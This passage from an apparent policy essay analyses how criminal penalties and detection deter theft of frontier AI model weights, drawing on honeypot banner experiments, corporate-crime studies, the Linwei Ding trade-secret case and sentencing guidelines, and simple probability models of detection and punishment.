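A stricter test is to threaten intruders who have already broken in, as the criminologist David Maimon and his co-authors did in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014). They set up computers solely to be attacked, and showed intruders a warning banner on some machines but not on others. They recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers in their first experiment and 3,768 on 502 computers in their second.

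The banner made intrusions shorter, but it did not reduce their number or make intruders leave immediately. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, meaning that an offender limits what he does without giving up crime. When intruders came back repeatedly, the banner shortened their visits less on computers with a fast internet connection. Perhaps they accepted more risk on a more useful machine. If so, warnings would probably work less well at a laboratory, since few machines are more useful than one that holds a frontier model.

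Shortening an intrusion helps only if the thief leaves before he finishes copying the weights. Copying two terabytes at one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours. A nervous intruder might give up sooner, especially if the laboratory limits how fast data can leave. But an intruder who has found the files he came for has a strong reason to stay.

In a later experiment, a banner had no significant effect on whether intruders moved around the system or changed its file permissions, according to *David Maimon* (Crime and Justice Research Alliance). *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* tested a message about surveillance, which is closer to a threat of certain punishment. Moneva and Leukfeldt list this experiment among those in which banners did not reduce the number of intrusions.

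They also note a serious criticism of this research, that it can't distinguish people from programs. Automated tools carry out many break-ins, and the threat of punishment can't deter a program. If most of the recorded intruders were programs, the experiments would understate the effect on people. The intrusions could also have been shorter partly because an unexpected message can make a simple program fail.

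The banner experiments are better designed than the studies of the booter market, because the researchers compared intruders who saw a warning with similar intruders who did not. But they did not vary the length of the threatened sentence or the chance of being caught, so their results can't show whether certainty or severity matters more.

### Business crime

A well-paid engineer has more in common with managers who fix prices or bribe officials than with teenagers who buy denial-of-service attacks. *What Works?* (2016), by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues, combined the results of studies on deterring corporate crime through new laws, punishments, inspections and other actions by regulators. Single measures had mixed results. Combinations of measures, such as regular inspections backed by penalties and by help with following the rules, reduced offending most consistently.

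This fits Mendes and McDonald's view that certainty and severity multiply each other, but the success of a combination doesn't show which part caused the effect. Regulators can also visit the same factory every year and measure its pollution, whereas a weight thief may offend once and leave nothing to inspect. A company that might buy stolen weights has premises, accounts and executives, so the review is more relevant to such a company than to the thief.

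Researchers can rarely observe managers deciding whether to break the law, so they ask about imaginary cases. In a vignette study, each person reads a short story about a manager who is considering an offence, then rates how likely they would be to commit it themselves. The researchers vary details of the story at random. Some readers may learn that a superior ordered the act, while others learn that the manager thought of it himself. If readers who were told of the order give higher ratings, the order explains the difference, because the versions were assigned at random.

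Raymond Paternoster and Simpson used this method in *Sanction Threats and Appeals to Morality* (1996), with stories about price fixing, bribery, false sales figures and illegal pollution. People who thought an offence seriously wrong said they were unlikely to commit it, and the threat of punishment made little difference to them. People with weaker moral objections responded more to the prospect of legal penalties and of losing others' respect.

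If engineers are similar, the law has to deter only the minority who don't think that stealing weights is very wrong. An average over all engineers would then understate how much that minority responds. A laboratory could also prevent some thefts by keeping its staff loyal, because an engineer who comes to believe that his employer is reckless may feel justified in taking the model, and would then start to weigh the risks.

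A manager who says in a vignette study that he would not pay a bribe has given up no money, is under no pressure from his boss and may want to look honest. Vignettes can show which details of a situation make people more willing to offend, but not how many would do it. The evidence about a detail is strong only if the researchers varied it at random. Paternoster and Simpson asked people to estimate the risk of punishment themselves rather than assigning it at random, and someone who dislikes an offence may also exaggerate its risks.

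A vignette study of weight theft would be cheap and quite informative. Researchers could give engineers a story in which the maximum sentence is five or 15 years and the laboratory does or doesn't log every copy, then ask them to rate the likelihood of theft. The ratings would show whether the sentence or the logging influences engineers more, though they would not predict the number of thefts.

### How far the results carry to weight thieves

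The employee who steals for gain has most in common with the managers in the vignettes. They are educated people with careers to protect, and those who were open to offending cared about losing respect as well as legal penalties. Yet most corporate crime benefits the offender's employer, and his colleagues may encourage it. An engineer who steals weights betrays his employer, so he is probably lonelier and more afraid of exposure. We can learn much less about him from booter customers. *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, describes them as mostly young people with little idea of how to avoid detection, and reports that very few hid their location when they visited seized sites.

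The people who run booters are the best comparison for the criminal hacker abroad. They offend for money, have technical skills and can often find legal work. Nearly half of those whose sites the FBI seized in 2022 did not bring them back, which suggests that a credible risk of arrest matters to some profit-seeking hackers. But booter operators have to advertise to strangers for months, while a weight thief can finish after one break-in and one sale. The thief may also be beyond the reach of law enforcement, since many leading cybercriminals live in places such as Russia, Nigeria or China, according to *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026).

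*How to Disrupt a Market* also argues that police can damage an illegal market by disrupting only some of its deliveries, which makes the market less efficient and reduces what sellers earn. Police could do this to the market for stolen weights by offering fake or damaged copies for sale. A buyer who had paid millions for useless files would be more suspicious of the next seller. That suspicion would reduce the hacker's gain, G, without anyone having to find him. The tactic would work less well against buyers who can test the model before paying.

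No one in these studies is known to work for a state, though the banner experiments may include a few state operators whom nobody can identify. State operators won't search Google for a hacking service, and a warning on the screen gives them no information that their superiors lack. Claims about how they respond to punishment have to rest on weaker evidence, such as FireEye's count of Chinese intrusions before and after the 2014 indictment.

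### Counting thefts that nobody sees

The most direct evidence would be counts of trade secrets stolen before and after a change in the penalty or the chance of being caught. Those counts are very hard to obtain. Researchers can count denial-of-service attacks because the traffic passes through their decoys, but nothing similar records the copying of a company's files.

The number of recorded thefts is the number of actual thefts, N, multiplied by the share that companies notice, d, and the share of those that they report, r:

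recorded thefts = N × d × r

Suppose there are 100 thefts a year, and companies notice 20 per cent of them and report half of those they notice. The official figure is ten. The government then pays for better monitoring, which deters a fifth of the thieves and doubles the share of thefts that companies notice. There are now 80 thefts, of which companies notice 32 and report 16, so recorded theft has risen by 60 per cent even though the policy has reduced actual theft.

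A heavier penalty can distort the figures in the same way. Companies may be more willing to report a theft if they expect a serious punishment, and prosecutors may take on more cases. Thieves may also hide their tracks better, which would make recorded thefts fall faster than real ones. The Danish researchers dealt with a similar problem by looking at charges the police brought too soon for the DNA register to have helped, but trade-secret cases have no obvious equivalent.

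There are also few cases to study. A researcher would need about 350 recorded thefts before the change and 280 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of one-fifth at the usual level of statistical significance, assuming that thefts occur independently and that reporting stays the same. No theft of a frontier model's weights has been confirmed, so nobody can run this test for weights alone. A researcher could study thefts of all trade secrets instead, but most trade secrets are customer lists, designs and formulas, which attract different thieves.

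The effect of federal law is also hard to measure because the law changes for the whole country at once. When Congress raised the fines for economic espionage in 2012, no state kept the old fines for comparison. State laws vary more, and economists such as Ivan Png have used the differences to study how much companies spend on research when the law protects their secrets better. But a company may spend more because it feels safer, even if theft has not fallen.

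Laboratories could get better data from decoys, which are files that look like model weights but have no value. A laboratory could record every attempt to copy them and, as Maimon and colleagues did, display a warning about monitoring on some systems but not others. Attempts might be so rare that several laboratories would have to pool their records for years, but the records would include thieves who would otherwise go unnoticed.

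## What courts do when the maximum penalty is high

A higher maximum penalty deters a thief only if he expects courts to use it. Judges in trade-secret cases usually impose a small fraction of the maximum. Linwei Ding, whose prosecution is the most similar so far to a weight-theft case, received a sentence of less than one year after a jury convicted him of seven offences that carry up to 15 years each and seven that carry up to 10 years each.

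### The files Ding copied

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that connect thousands of chips into a single supercomputer for training AI models. In May 2022 he spoke to the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that wanted a chief technology officer, and began copying files the same month. According to The Wire China, a news magazine about Chinese business, he pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal network into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google account. By spring 2023 he had transferred 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Prosecutors said that 105 of them contained trade secrets. The secrets concerned chips, hardware and software, not model weights.

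Rongshu offered Ding about $14,000 a month. He accepted, but left in April 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan. That November he told investors in Beijing that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing platforms like Google's. He seems to have known he was in danger, since he wrote to a colleague that he wouldn't dare go back to the United States for some time, but he went back in December.

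Google had missed the copying for about 18 months. Its monitoring software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day, and Ding's pasting removed the authors' names and folder names that the software looked for. In early December 2023, security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files. When an investigator called him, Ding denied having another job, and he signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents. The investigator closed the case, unaware that Ding had taken the call in China at one in the morning and that an intern had been swiping Ding's badge at the office.

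At the end of December 2023, somebody outside Google told the company about the Beijing presentation. Google suspended Ding's access within about an hour and contacted the FBI on 5 January 2024. Agents searched his house the next day. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January, so if the tip had come a week later, American courts would probably never have tried him.

### From 14 counts to seven

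Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft in March 2024. In February 2025 they expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria let the espionage counts go to trial because the law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft, Courthouse News reported. But in April 2025 he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. In June he called it "dubious" that Ding had been trying to benefit China rather than himself.

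In January 2026 the jury took less than three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts. On 20 August Chhabria overturned the seven espionage convictions. Ding had copied the files between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from September to December 2023. Chhabria wrote that even this evidence suggested only an intent "to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

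Prosecutors also pointed out that Ding had downloaded the files to his own laptop in December 2023, when he was seeking Chinese state partners. Chhabria replied that they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft. Ding's lawyer said prosecutors could have fixed this at trial with a few sentences. The espionage counts therefore failed partly because of how prosecutors argued the case.

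*United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, by the lawyers Adams and Brown (2026), observes that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of his intent. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria considered the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". An engineer who copied model weights and looked for a foreign buyer only afterwards could make the same defence. That defence would not protect him once he sent the files to a foreign government, because the espionage law covers sending a secret as well as copying it.

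### Less than a year in prison

*Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026) reports that prosecutors asked for a sentence of nearly six years. The defence asked for three months of home confinement. Ding's lawyers said that he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company, that Zhisuan was defunct and that he might be deported. They argued that these losses and the publicity were enough to deter others.

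Chhabria disagreed. He considered both general deterrence (discouraging other people) and specific deterrence (discouraging Ding himself), and Mint reported him saying that "the idea of a noncustodial sentence is hard to swallow for me". On 1 September he sentenced Ding to 11 months and 29 days in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. He also fined Ding, but reports of the amount conflict. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gave it as $2,500, while Mint gave it as $25,000. Both figures are far below the maximum of $250,000 on each count.

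The missing day may matter because, under American immigration law, a foreigner sentenced to a year or more for a theft offence is much less likely to avoid deportation. Ding is a permanent resident with a young son, so he may fear deportation more than a few extra months in prison.

Chhabria's reasoning resembles Judge Alsup's in sentencing Anthony Levandowski, the engineer who took Google's self-driving car files. Both judges thought home confinement would be too weak a deterrent, and neither thought deterrence required many years in prison.

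The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a Chinese start-up programme that had invested in Zhisuan) and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. It used a 2022 law against the theft of American intellectual property, which does not require a criminal conviction. According to the official listing copied in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), the government froze any American property belonging to one MiraclePlus fund, banned transactions with the fund other than imports of goods, and restricted bank loans to it. China's commerce ministry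 objected and promised unspecified "necessary measures".

Sanctions on Zhisuan can achieve little if the company is defunct. Sanctions on MiraclePlus could make other investors more careful about where a founder's technology came from, which would reduce what a thief can earn. But prosecutors alleged that Ding deceived MiraclePlus with a false reference from a Google vice-president, and an investor deceived in this way has no reason to think it is risking sanctions.

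### How estimated loss sets the sentence

The low sentence results more from the federal sentencing guidelines than from the maximum. The United States Sentencing Commission writes the guidelines, and a judge must consult them but may depart from them. For trade-secret theft, the judge starts at offence level 6, adds levels according to the victim's loss, makes other adjustments, and looks up the final level in a table of prison terms.

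Loss means the actual loss or the intended loss, whichever is greater. Intended loss is the financial harm the defendant purposely tried to cause. The table gives the ranges for a first offender under the guidelines in force when Chhabria sentenced Ding. The only adjustment it includes is the one for a theft that the defendant knew or intended would benefit a foreign government.

| Loss | Range without foreign-government benefit | Range with it |
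|---|---|---|
| None | 0–6 months | 15–21 months |
| $1 million | 33–41 months | 51–63 months |
| $10 million | 63–78 months | 97–121 months |
| $100 million | 97–121 months | 151–188 months |
| $1 billion | 188–235 months | 292–365 months |

Ding's lawyers argued for a sentencing range of zero to six months, saying that Google had lost nothing and prosecutors could not show that he meant to harm it, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). They relied on Chhabria's earlier finding that Ding had never used the documents to build a product. Chhabria appears to have accepted the range, but he thought up to six months was too little for so serious an offence, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). He imposed a sentence about twice as long as the top of the range.

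The same argument could arise over model weights. The laboratory still has its copy, and a thief who wants to get rich may not care whether his employer loses anything, so his lawyers could argue that the loss is zero. Prosecutors could reply that the guidelines let a judge estimate the loss from the cost of developing the secret, which for a frontier model may be hundreds of millions of dollars. A first offender's recommended sentence could therefore range from no prison time to more than ten years, depending on which figure the judge accepts.

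Appeals courts check the loss calculation carefully. In 2022 a federal judge sentenced Xiaorong You, a chemist, to 14 years in prison for economic espionage and related crimes involving secret coatings for drink cans. The appeals court upheld her conviction in 2023 but threw out the sentence because the judge had miscalculated the intended loss.

Raising the maximum for trade-secret theft from 10 years to 20 would change most of these ranges only slightly. The guidelines start at level 7 instead of level 6 if the maximum is 20 years or more. With a loss of $1 million, the range would rise from 33–41 months to 37–46 months. A higher maximum would matter more for a loss of $1 billion, since a judge cannot impose 188 months for a single count that carries at most 120. But prosecutors can already avoid that limit by proving several counts, because the judge can order the prison terms to run one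 after another.

### What Congress changed in 2012

The Foreign and Economic Espionage Penalty Enhancement Act of 2012, which became law in January 2013, raised the maximum fine for individuals convicted of economic espionage from $500,000 to $5 million. For organisations, it added an alternative maximum fine of three times the secret's value. The Obama administration had recommended raising the maximum prison term from 15 years to at least 20, but Congress left it at 15.

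Congress also told the Sentencing Commission in the Act to review its guidelines. In November 2013 the commission raised the increase for a theft meant to benefit a foreign government from two levels to four and set a minimum of level 14. It added a separate two-level increase for thieves who knew or intended that the secrets would leave the country. For a $10 million loss, the change from two levels to four raises the bottom of the foreign-government range from 78 months to 97. The commission's revision therefore probably affected prison terms more than the Act's changes to the criminal code did.

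There is no clear sign that sentences rose afterwards. In 2010 a judge gave Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer, 15 years and eight months for economic espionage and other crimes. In 2020 Hao Zhang, a professor at Tianjin University, received 18 months for economic espionage and trade-secret theft. The two cases are too different to show much about the Act's effect, since Chung had spied for China for decades.

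Changes in the number of charges are just as hard to interpret. The first Trump administration started the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, in 2018, and the Biden administration ended it in 2022. Prosecutors could have brought more cases in those years without any change in the penalties.

### Other sentences for stealing trade secrets

The table compares Ding's sentence with five others. The maximum is for the most serious single count of conviction.

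| Defendant | Convicted of | Maximum per count | Prison sentence | Link to a foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | Trade-secret theft, seven counts, after trial | 10 years | 1 day under a year | Sought Chinese state partners; judge found espionage unproven |
| Anthony Levandowski | Trade-secret theft, one count, guilty plea | 10 years | 18 months; pardoned | None |
| Peter Kim | Trade-secret theft, guilty plea | 10 years | 8 months | Worked for a start-up based in China |
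| Chenguang Gong | Trade-secret theft, one count, guilty plea | 10 years | 46 months | Had applied to Chinese state talent programmes |
| Hao Zhang | Economic espionage and trade-secret theft, after trial | 15 years | 18 months | Worked with a Chinese state university |
| Xu Yanjun | Conspiracy and attempt to commit both crimes, after trial | 15 years | 20 years; freed in prisoner exchange | Chinese intelligence officer |

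Kim stole secrets from the chip company Broadcom before he left and then consulted them at his new job, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. Gong took more than 3,600 files from a research company, including technology for detecting nuclear missile launches, and the judge also fined him $100,000, the Department of Justice announced. President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021, before Levandowski had begun his prison term.

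Of the five defendants who were not intelligence officers, only Gong received more than a sixth of the maximum for a single count. His sentence was almost four times as long as Ding's, although prosecutors never charged him with espionage. The danger of helping an enemy evade missile detection may explain some of the difference, and the sentencing guidelines may explain some too. Gong's plea agreement put the intended loss above $3.5 million. Under the guidelines, that loss alone, with the usual reduction for pleading guilty, gives a range of 37 to 46 months.

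### Pleading guilty to avoid a longer sentence

A maximum that judges rarely impose may still help prosecutors to obtain convictions. A defendant who cares only about his average time in prison will accept a plea bargain if the sentence offered is shorter than:

π × T

Here π is his chance of conviction at trial, and T is the sentence he expects if the jury convicts him. Suppose π is 80 per cent. If he expects six years after a trial, he should accept any offer below 4.8 years. If a new law makes him expect ten, he should accept anything below eight. Prosecutors can then avoid a trial by offering six years, which he would have refused before. On this view, severity increases certainty, because prosecutors have time to convict more of the thieves whom investigators identify. Severity also puts more pressure on innocent defendants to plead guilty.

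The maximum affects this calculation only by changing T. A defendant whose lawyer knows the guidelines will give little weight to a maximum that judges rarely approach. Ding's sentence may have weakened prosecutors' bargaining position, because a defendant in a similar case who now expects one year after a trial should refuse any offer longer than about ten months.

Levandowski faced 33 counts and pleaded guilty to one, which fits the leverage theory but is weak evidence that a high maximum caused his plea, because more than nine in ten federal convictions come from guilty pleas, including for crimes with modest maximums. Ding went to trial even after prosecutors added the espionage counts. Defendants who went to trial did not always receive longer sentences than those who pleaded guilty. Ding received a shorter sentence than Levandowski or Gong, and Zhang received the same sentence as Levandowski.

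### Reasonable doubt and heavy penalties

The economist James Andreoni argued in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (1991) that higher penalties can make convictions less likely. He assumed that jurors are more afraid of convicting an innocent person when the penalty is heavier, and so want stronger proof. Becker had mentioned the same possibility, but Andreoni made it central. If he is right, raising the penalty also reduces the chance of punishment, and beyond some point, raising it further may weaken deterrence.

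A simple version shows why. Let B be the harm a juror sees in acquitting a guilty person, and a × S the harm he sees in convicting an innocent one who would serve S years. He convicts only if he thinks the probability of guilt is above:

(a × S) / (B + a × S)

Suppose that when the sentence is five years, he considers a wrongful conviction four times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. He then needs to be 80 per cent sure of guilt to convict. Suppose also that when defendants are guilty, the evidence makes him anywhere from 70 to 100 per cent sure, with every level equally likely.

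| Sentence | Confidence needed | Guilty defendants convicted | Average sentence per guilty defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 80% | 67% | 3.3 years |
| 10 years | 89% | 37% | 3.7 years |
| 15 years | 92% | 26% | 3.8 years |

Tripling the sentence raises the average punishment by only about 15 per cent and lets many more guilty people go free. Someone who fears conviction itself more than the length of the sentence would be less deterred. But jurors may think it worse to acquit someone who stole a dangerous AI model than someone who stole a customer list. They would then need less confidence in the defendant's guilt to convict, so a more harmful crime can carry a heavier penalty without as many guilty people being acquitted.

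Andreoni's argument that harsher penalties make conviction less likely applies poorly to American trade-secret trials. Federal judges normally don't tell jurors what sentence a defendant faces, although jurors may guess that espionage carries a long one. Judges know the penalties, but these offences have no minimum prison term, so a judge who thinks 15 years would be unjust can impose one year instead of acquitting. The effect should be stronger if Congress sets a mandatory minimum, because judges would lose that option.

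I don't think Ding's case is good support for Andreoni. Judge Chhabria knew the penalties and threw out the counts with the higher maximum, but his objection was about when Ding formed his intention, and he left standing seven convictions that carried up to ten years each.

### How little six cases can prove

These six cases are too few and too different from one another to show how a higher maximum affects what courts do. They attracted attention partly because the secrets or the defendants were unusual, and they leave out thieves whom prosecutors declined to charge. A better test would compare many similar defendants before and after Congress raised the maximum for one offence but not for another.

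A larger set of cases suggests that short sentences are normal. The law professor Andrew Chongseh Kim studied Economic Espionage Act cases from 1996 to 2015 in *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018). Convicted defendants with Chinese names received about two years on average, and those with Western names about one. This gap is a reason to take Chhabria's remark about other countries seriously, although differences between the crimes could explain some of the gap.

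An engineer who looked up these cases would probably expect a sentence between a few months and four years. The Italian pardon suggests that extra months in that range can still deter people. The Sentencing Commission could add them by setting a minimum offence level for stealing the weights of the most capable models, as it did in 2013 for thefts meant to benefit a foreign government. Judges would then have a reason to impose a substantial sentence even when nobody can prove a loss.

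## How likely a weight thief is to be noticed, identified and convicted

An engineer who expects two or three years in prison if convicted still has to judge how likely conviction is. People who want heavier penalties usually assume the chance is low and hard to change, while people who want better detection think it could rise substantially. Nobody has measured it for weight theft, but considering separately how likely a thief is to be noticed, identified and convicted makes it easier to see where thieves escape and which improvements would matter.

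### Four steps to a conviction

Before a court can punish a weight thief, somebody must notice the theft, investigators must work out who did it, the police must get him into custody, and prosecutors must prove the case. The chance of punishment is the product of four probabilities:

P(punished) = P(noticed) × P(identified) × P(in custody) × P(convicted)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. P(identified), for example, is the share of noticed thefts that investigators trace to the right person. The product can be low even when each step usually succeeds. If each succeeds 70 per cent of the time, the thief has a 24 per cent chance of being punished.

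The theft of model weights is hard to notice because copying them leaves the original in place. A laboratory can go on using its weights and see no difference, whereas a company would soon miss a stolen prototype. The laboratory learns of the theft only from records of who opened or moved the files, from an informant, or from the copy turning up somewhere. If a buyer runs the model privately, the copy may never turn up.

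Identification can fail even when the laboratory has good records. A log normally shows which account copied the weights, but several engineers may share that account, or it may be one that automated programs use and no individual owns. A hacker who has stolen an employee's password is even harder to identify, because the log contains the employee's name.

Custody depends mostly on whether the thief lives in the United States or, like Xu Yanjun, travels to a country that will extradite him.

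A conviction requires evidence that prosecutors can use in open court. When a state steals weights, the best evidence may come from an American spy or an intercepted message, and revealing it could mean losing that source. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge may let prosecutors use an unclassified summary instead. If no summary would give the defendant a fair trial, the government may have to choose between exposing the source and dropping the charge. When an employee is charged, his lawyers may argue that he had permission to copy the files, that the laboratory protected them carelessly, or that he never meant to benefit anyone else.

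### The chance of noticing a transfer

Suppose the laboratory's monitoring has the same chance, p, of spotting a transfer on each day that it continues. The thief escapes notice for T days with probability (1 − p)^T, so the chance that the laboratory notices him is:

1 − (1 − p)^T

| Length of transfer | Daily chance of 0.1% | Daily chance of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.1% | 1% |
| 30 days | 3% | 26% |
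| 180 days | 16% | 84% |

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, used this formula to estimate how often a theft over a network would succeed. They assumed a 0.1 per cent daily chance of detection, because they expected intruders to keep their activity inconspicuous, but said the true value depends heavily on the situation. Neither column of the table contains measured values.

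Under the formula, a slower transfer is more likely to be noticed. With the hardware limit described earlier, copying two terabytes would take about 230 days, and a laboratory with a 1 per cent chance of noticing the transfer each day would have a 90 per cent chance of noticing it before it finished. A limit intended to block theft would therefore also make punishment more likely.

However, this works only if the daily chance of detection stays the same when the transfer slows down. A thief who takes 300 days instead of 30 may be a tenth as likely to be noticed each day, in which case his total risk is 26 per cent either way. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out any link between how active an intruder is and how likely he is to be detected. A laboratory can partly address this by setting its alarms to go off when anyone uses most of the permitted connection day after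 day.

A more serious weakness is that the formula treats each day's chance of detection as independent. Monitoring that misses a method on the first day will probably miss it on the hundredth. Suppose half of all thieves use a method that the software detects 2 per cent of the time each day, and the other half use one that it never detects. The average chance on the first day is still 1 per cent, but over 180 days the laboratory notices only 49 per cent of thieves, rather than the 84 per cent the formula gives.

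Google missed Linwei Ding's copying for about 18 months. If a thief had a constant 1 per cent chance of being noticed each day, he would have only a 0.4 per cent chance of going unnoticed for that long. At 0.1 per cent a day, he would have a 58 per cent chance. One case can't settle the daily figure, but 1 per cent looks optimistic for an ordinary corporate system, particularly as thieves who were never noticed can't be counted.

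Theft is hard to detect partly because of false alarms. At Google's six million uploads and downloads a day, a rule that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would produce 600 false alarms daily. Weights should be easier to monitor than documents, since few people have a legitimate reason to move such large files. Brown and colleagues add that unusual traffic stands out on a server that handles only customers' questions, because its normal traffic is predictable, although large swings in demand can hide it.

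### Three thieves compared

The next table applies the four steps to the three kinds of thief. The inputs are illustrative guesses.

| Thief | Noticed | Identified | In custody | Convicted | Chance of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee acting for gain | 50% | 80% | 90% | 80% | 28.8% |
| Criminal hacker abroad | 40% | 30% | 15% | 90% | 1.6% |
| State operator | 30% | 50% | 2% | 90% | 0.27% |

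The employee has a high chance of being identified and taken into custody because he works under his own name and lives near the court. The operator is the hardest to notice, but investigators may identify him more often than an ordinary criminal because intelligence agencies already watch foreign services closely. The two foreigners have a higher chance of conviction once in custody, assuming prosecutors seek extradition only when their evidence is strong.

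On these figures, the employee is about 18 times as likely to be punished as the criminal hacker and more than 100 times as likely as the operator. The table below gives each one's expected punishment, with future years discounted at the 5 per cent rate used earlier, so a ten-year sentence feels like 7.9 years.

| Change | Employee | Criminal hacker abroad | State operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (10-year sentence) | 2.3 years | 47 days | 8 days |
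| Sentence doubles to 20 years | 3.6 years | 75 days | 12 days |
| Chance of noticing doubles | 4.5 years | 93 days | 16 days |

Doubling the chance of noticing a theft has the larger effect in every column, but for the employee it would mean noticing every theft, which no laboratory can guarantee. A more realistic rise, from 50 to about 80 per cent, would have the same effect as ten extra years in prison, though it would still be a large improvement.

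The employee would also lose his career if the theft became known. The engineer in the earlier example hopes to gain $10 million, has $6 million of future earnings at stake and would pay $2 million to avoid each felt year in prison. With the employee's probabilities, his expected loss is about $6.9 million. Doubling the sentence raises it to $9.7 million, which is slightly less than he hopes to gain and so does not deter him. Raising the chance of noticing to 80 per cent increases the risk to his career as well as the risk of prison, so his expected loss rises to $11.1 million, which is enough to deter him.

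Neither a laboratory nor Congress can do much to raise the operator's expected punishment. A life sentence would raise it from 8 days to 18. Noticing every theft and identifying every operator would raise it only to 52 days, because he would still have only a 2 per cent chance of ending up in custody.

The criminal hacker's expected punishment is easier to raise. If investigators noticed every theft and identified every thief, it would be about 1.1 years. Better cooperation with foreign police would also help. Raising his chance of arrest after identification from 15 to 45 per cent would triple his expected punishment to 140 days, almost twice what a 20-year sentence would achieve.

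### Which results survive other guesses

The four inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. The table below gives a pessimistic and an optimistic guess for each step, in the same order as before, and the resulting expected punishment for a ten-year sentence.

| Thief | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Employee acting for gain | 10% × 50% × 70% × 60% = 2.1%, or 60 days | 80% × 95% × 95% × 90% = 65%, or 5.1 years |
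| Criminal hacker abroad | 10% × 10% × 5% × 80% = 0.04%, or 1 day | 70% × 60% × 40% × 95% = 16%, or 1.3 years |
| State operator | 5% × 20% × 0.5% × 80% = 0.004%, or 3 hours | 70% × 80% × 5% × 95% = 2.7%, or 76 days |

The conclusion about state operators is the safest. Even on optimistic guesses the operator expects less than three months.

The claim that employees already run a serious risk is much less certain. An employee's expected punishment could be anywhere from two months to five years, mostly because the chance that the laboratory notices the theft is the least known of the inputs. How employees rank against other thieves is more certain. If the other estimates are right, an employee is more likely to be punished than a criminal hacker as long as laboratories notice at least 3 per cent of thefts by employees. Employees rank below operators only if the lowest guesses for employees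 are combined with the highest ones for operators.

Doubling a probability raises the expected punishment more than doubling the sentence does, whatever the four inputs are, because the inputs multiply both results equally. The size of the advantage depends on the length of the original sentence. The thief heavily discounts the ten years added by doubling a ten-year sentence, but courts rarely impose ten years. With a one-year sentence, close to what Ding received, the employee's expected punishment is 103 days. Doubling the sentence raises that to 200 days, and doubling the chance that the theft is noticed raises it to 205.

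Impatience is therefore a good reason not to raise sentences from 10 years to 20, but a poor reason not to raise them from one year to two. For short sentences, the case for certainty has to rest on evidence from ordinary crime and on the fact that exposure destroys a thief's career. A risk-averse engineer might even be deterred more by a second year in prison than by better monitoring.

### The recording device at OpenAI

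A prosecution that began in October 2026 shows how quickly a suspect can be identified, although it involves no known theft of weights and the defendant has pleaded not guilty. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff at OpenAI's San Francisco offices found a recording device on about 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI worked out that it had been there since about 28 September. Security cameras had filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer not authorised to attend meetings in that room, nearby on several dates.

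The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, nine days after the discovery, and he first appeared in court on 13 October. OpenAI said it had used its own AI models to understand the device and trace it to an employee. According to Quinn's *Saudi OpenAI employee charged with bugging ChatGPT owner's headquarters*, the company also said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

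Noticing the recording seems to have taken longer than identifying the suspect. Prosecutors said in a 23 November filing that Alfozan's computer held dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI from throughout September, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). If that is right, the recording went on for weeks before anyone found a device. Investigators then had the device and camera footage to work with. Someone who copies weights over a network may leave neither, so a laboratory would need access logs as good as camera footage for identifying a thief.

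Prosecutors say that Alfozan had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, three days after his arrest. His lawyer disputed that he meant to flee and pointed to a US citizenship interview scheduled for November. The United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia. Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October, saying that "once he leaves, there's no getting him back" (The Straits Times, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*). Prosecutors cited the case of Ali Alzabarah, a former Twitter employee accused of helping Saudi officials, who left the country before they could charge him. A jury convicted Alzabarah's former colleague Ahmad Abouammo in 2022.

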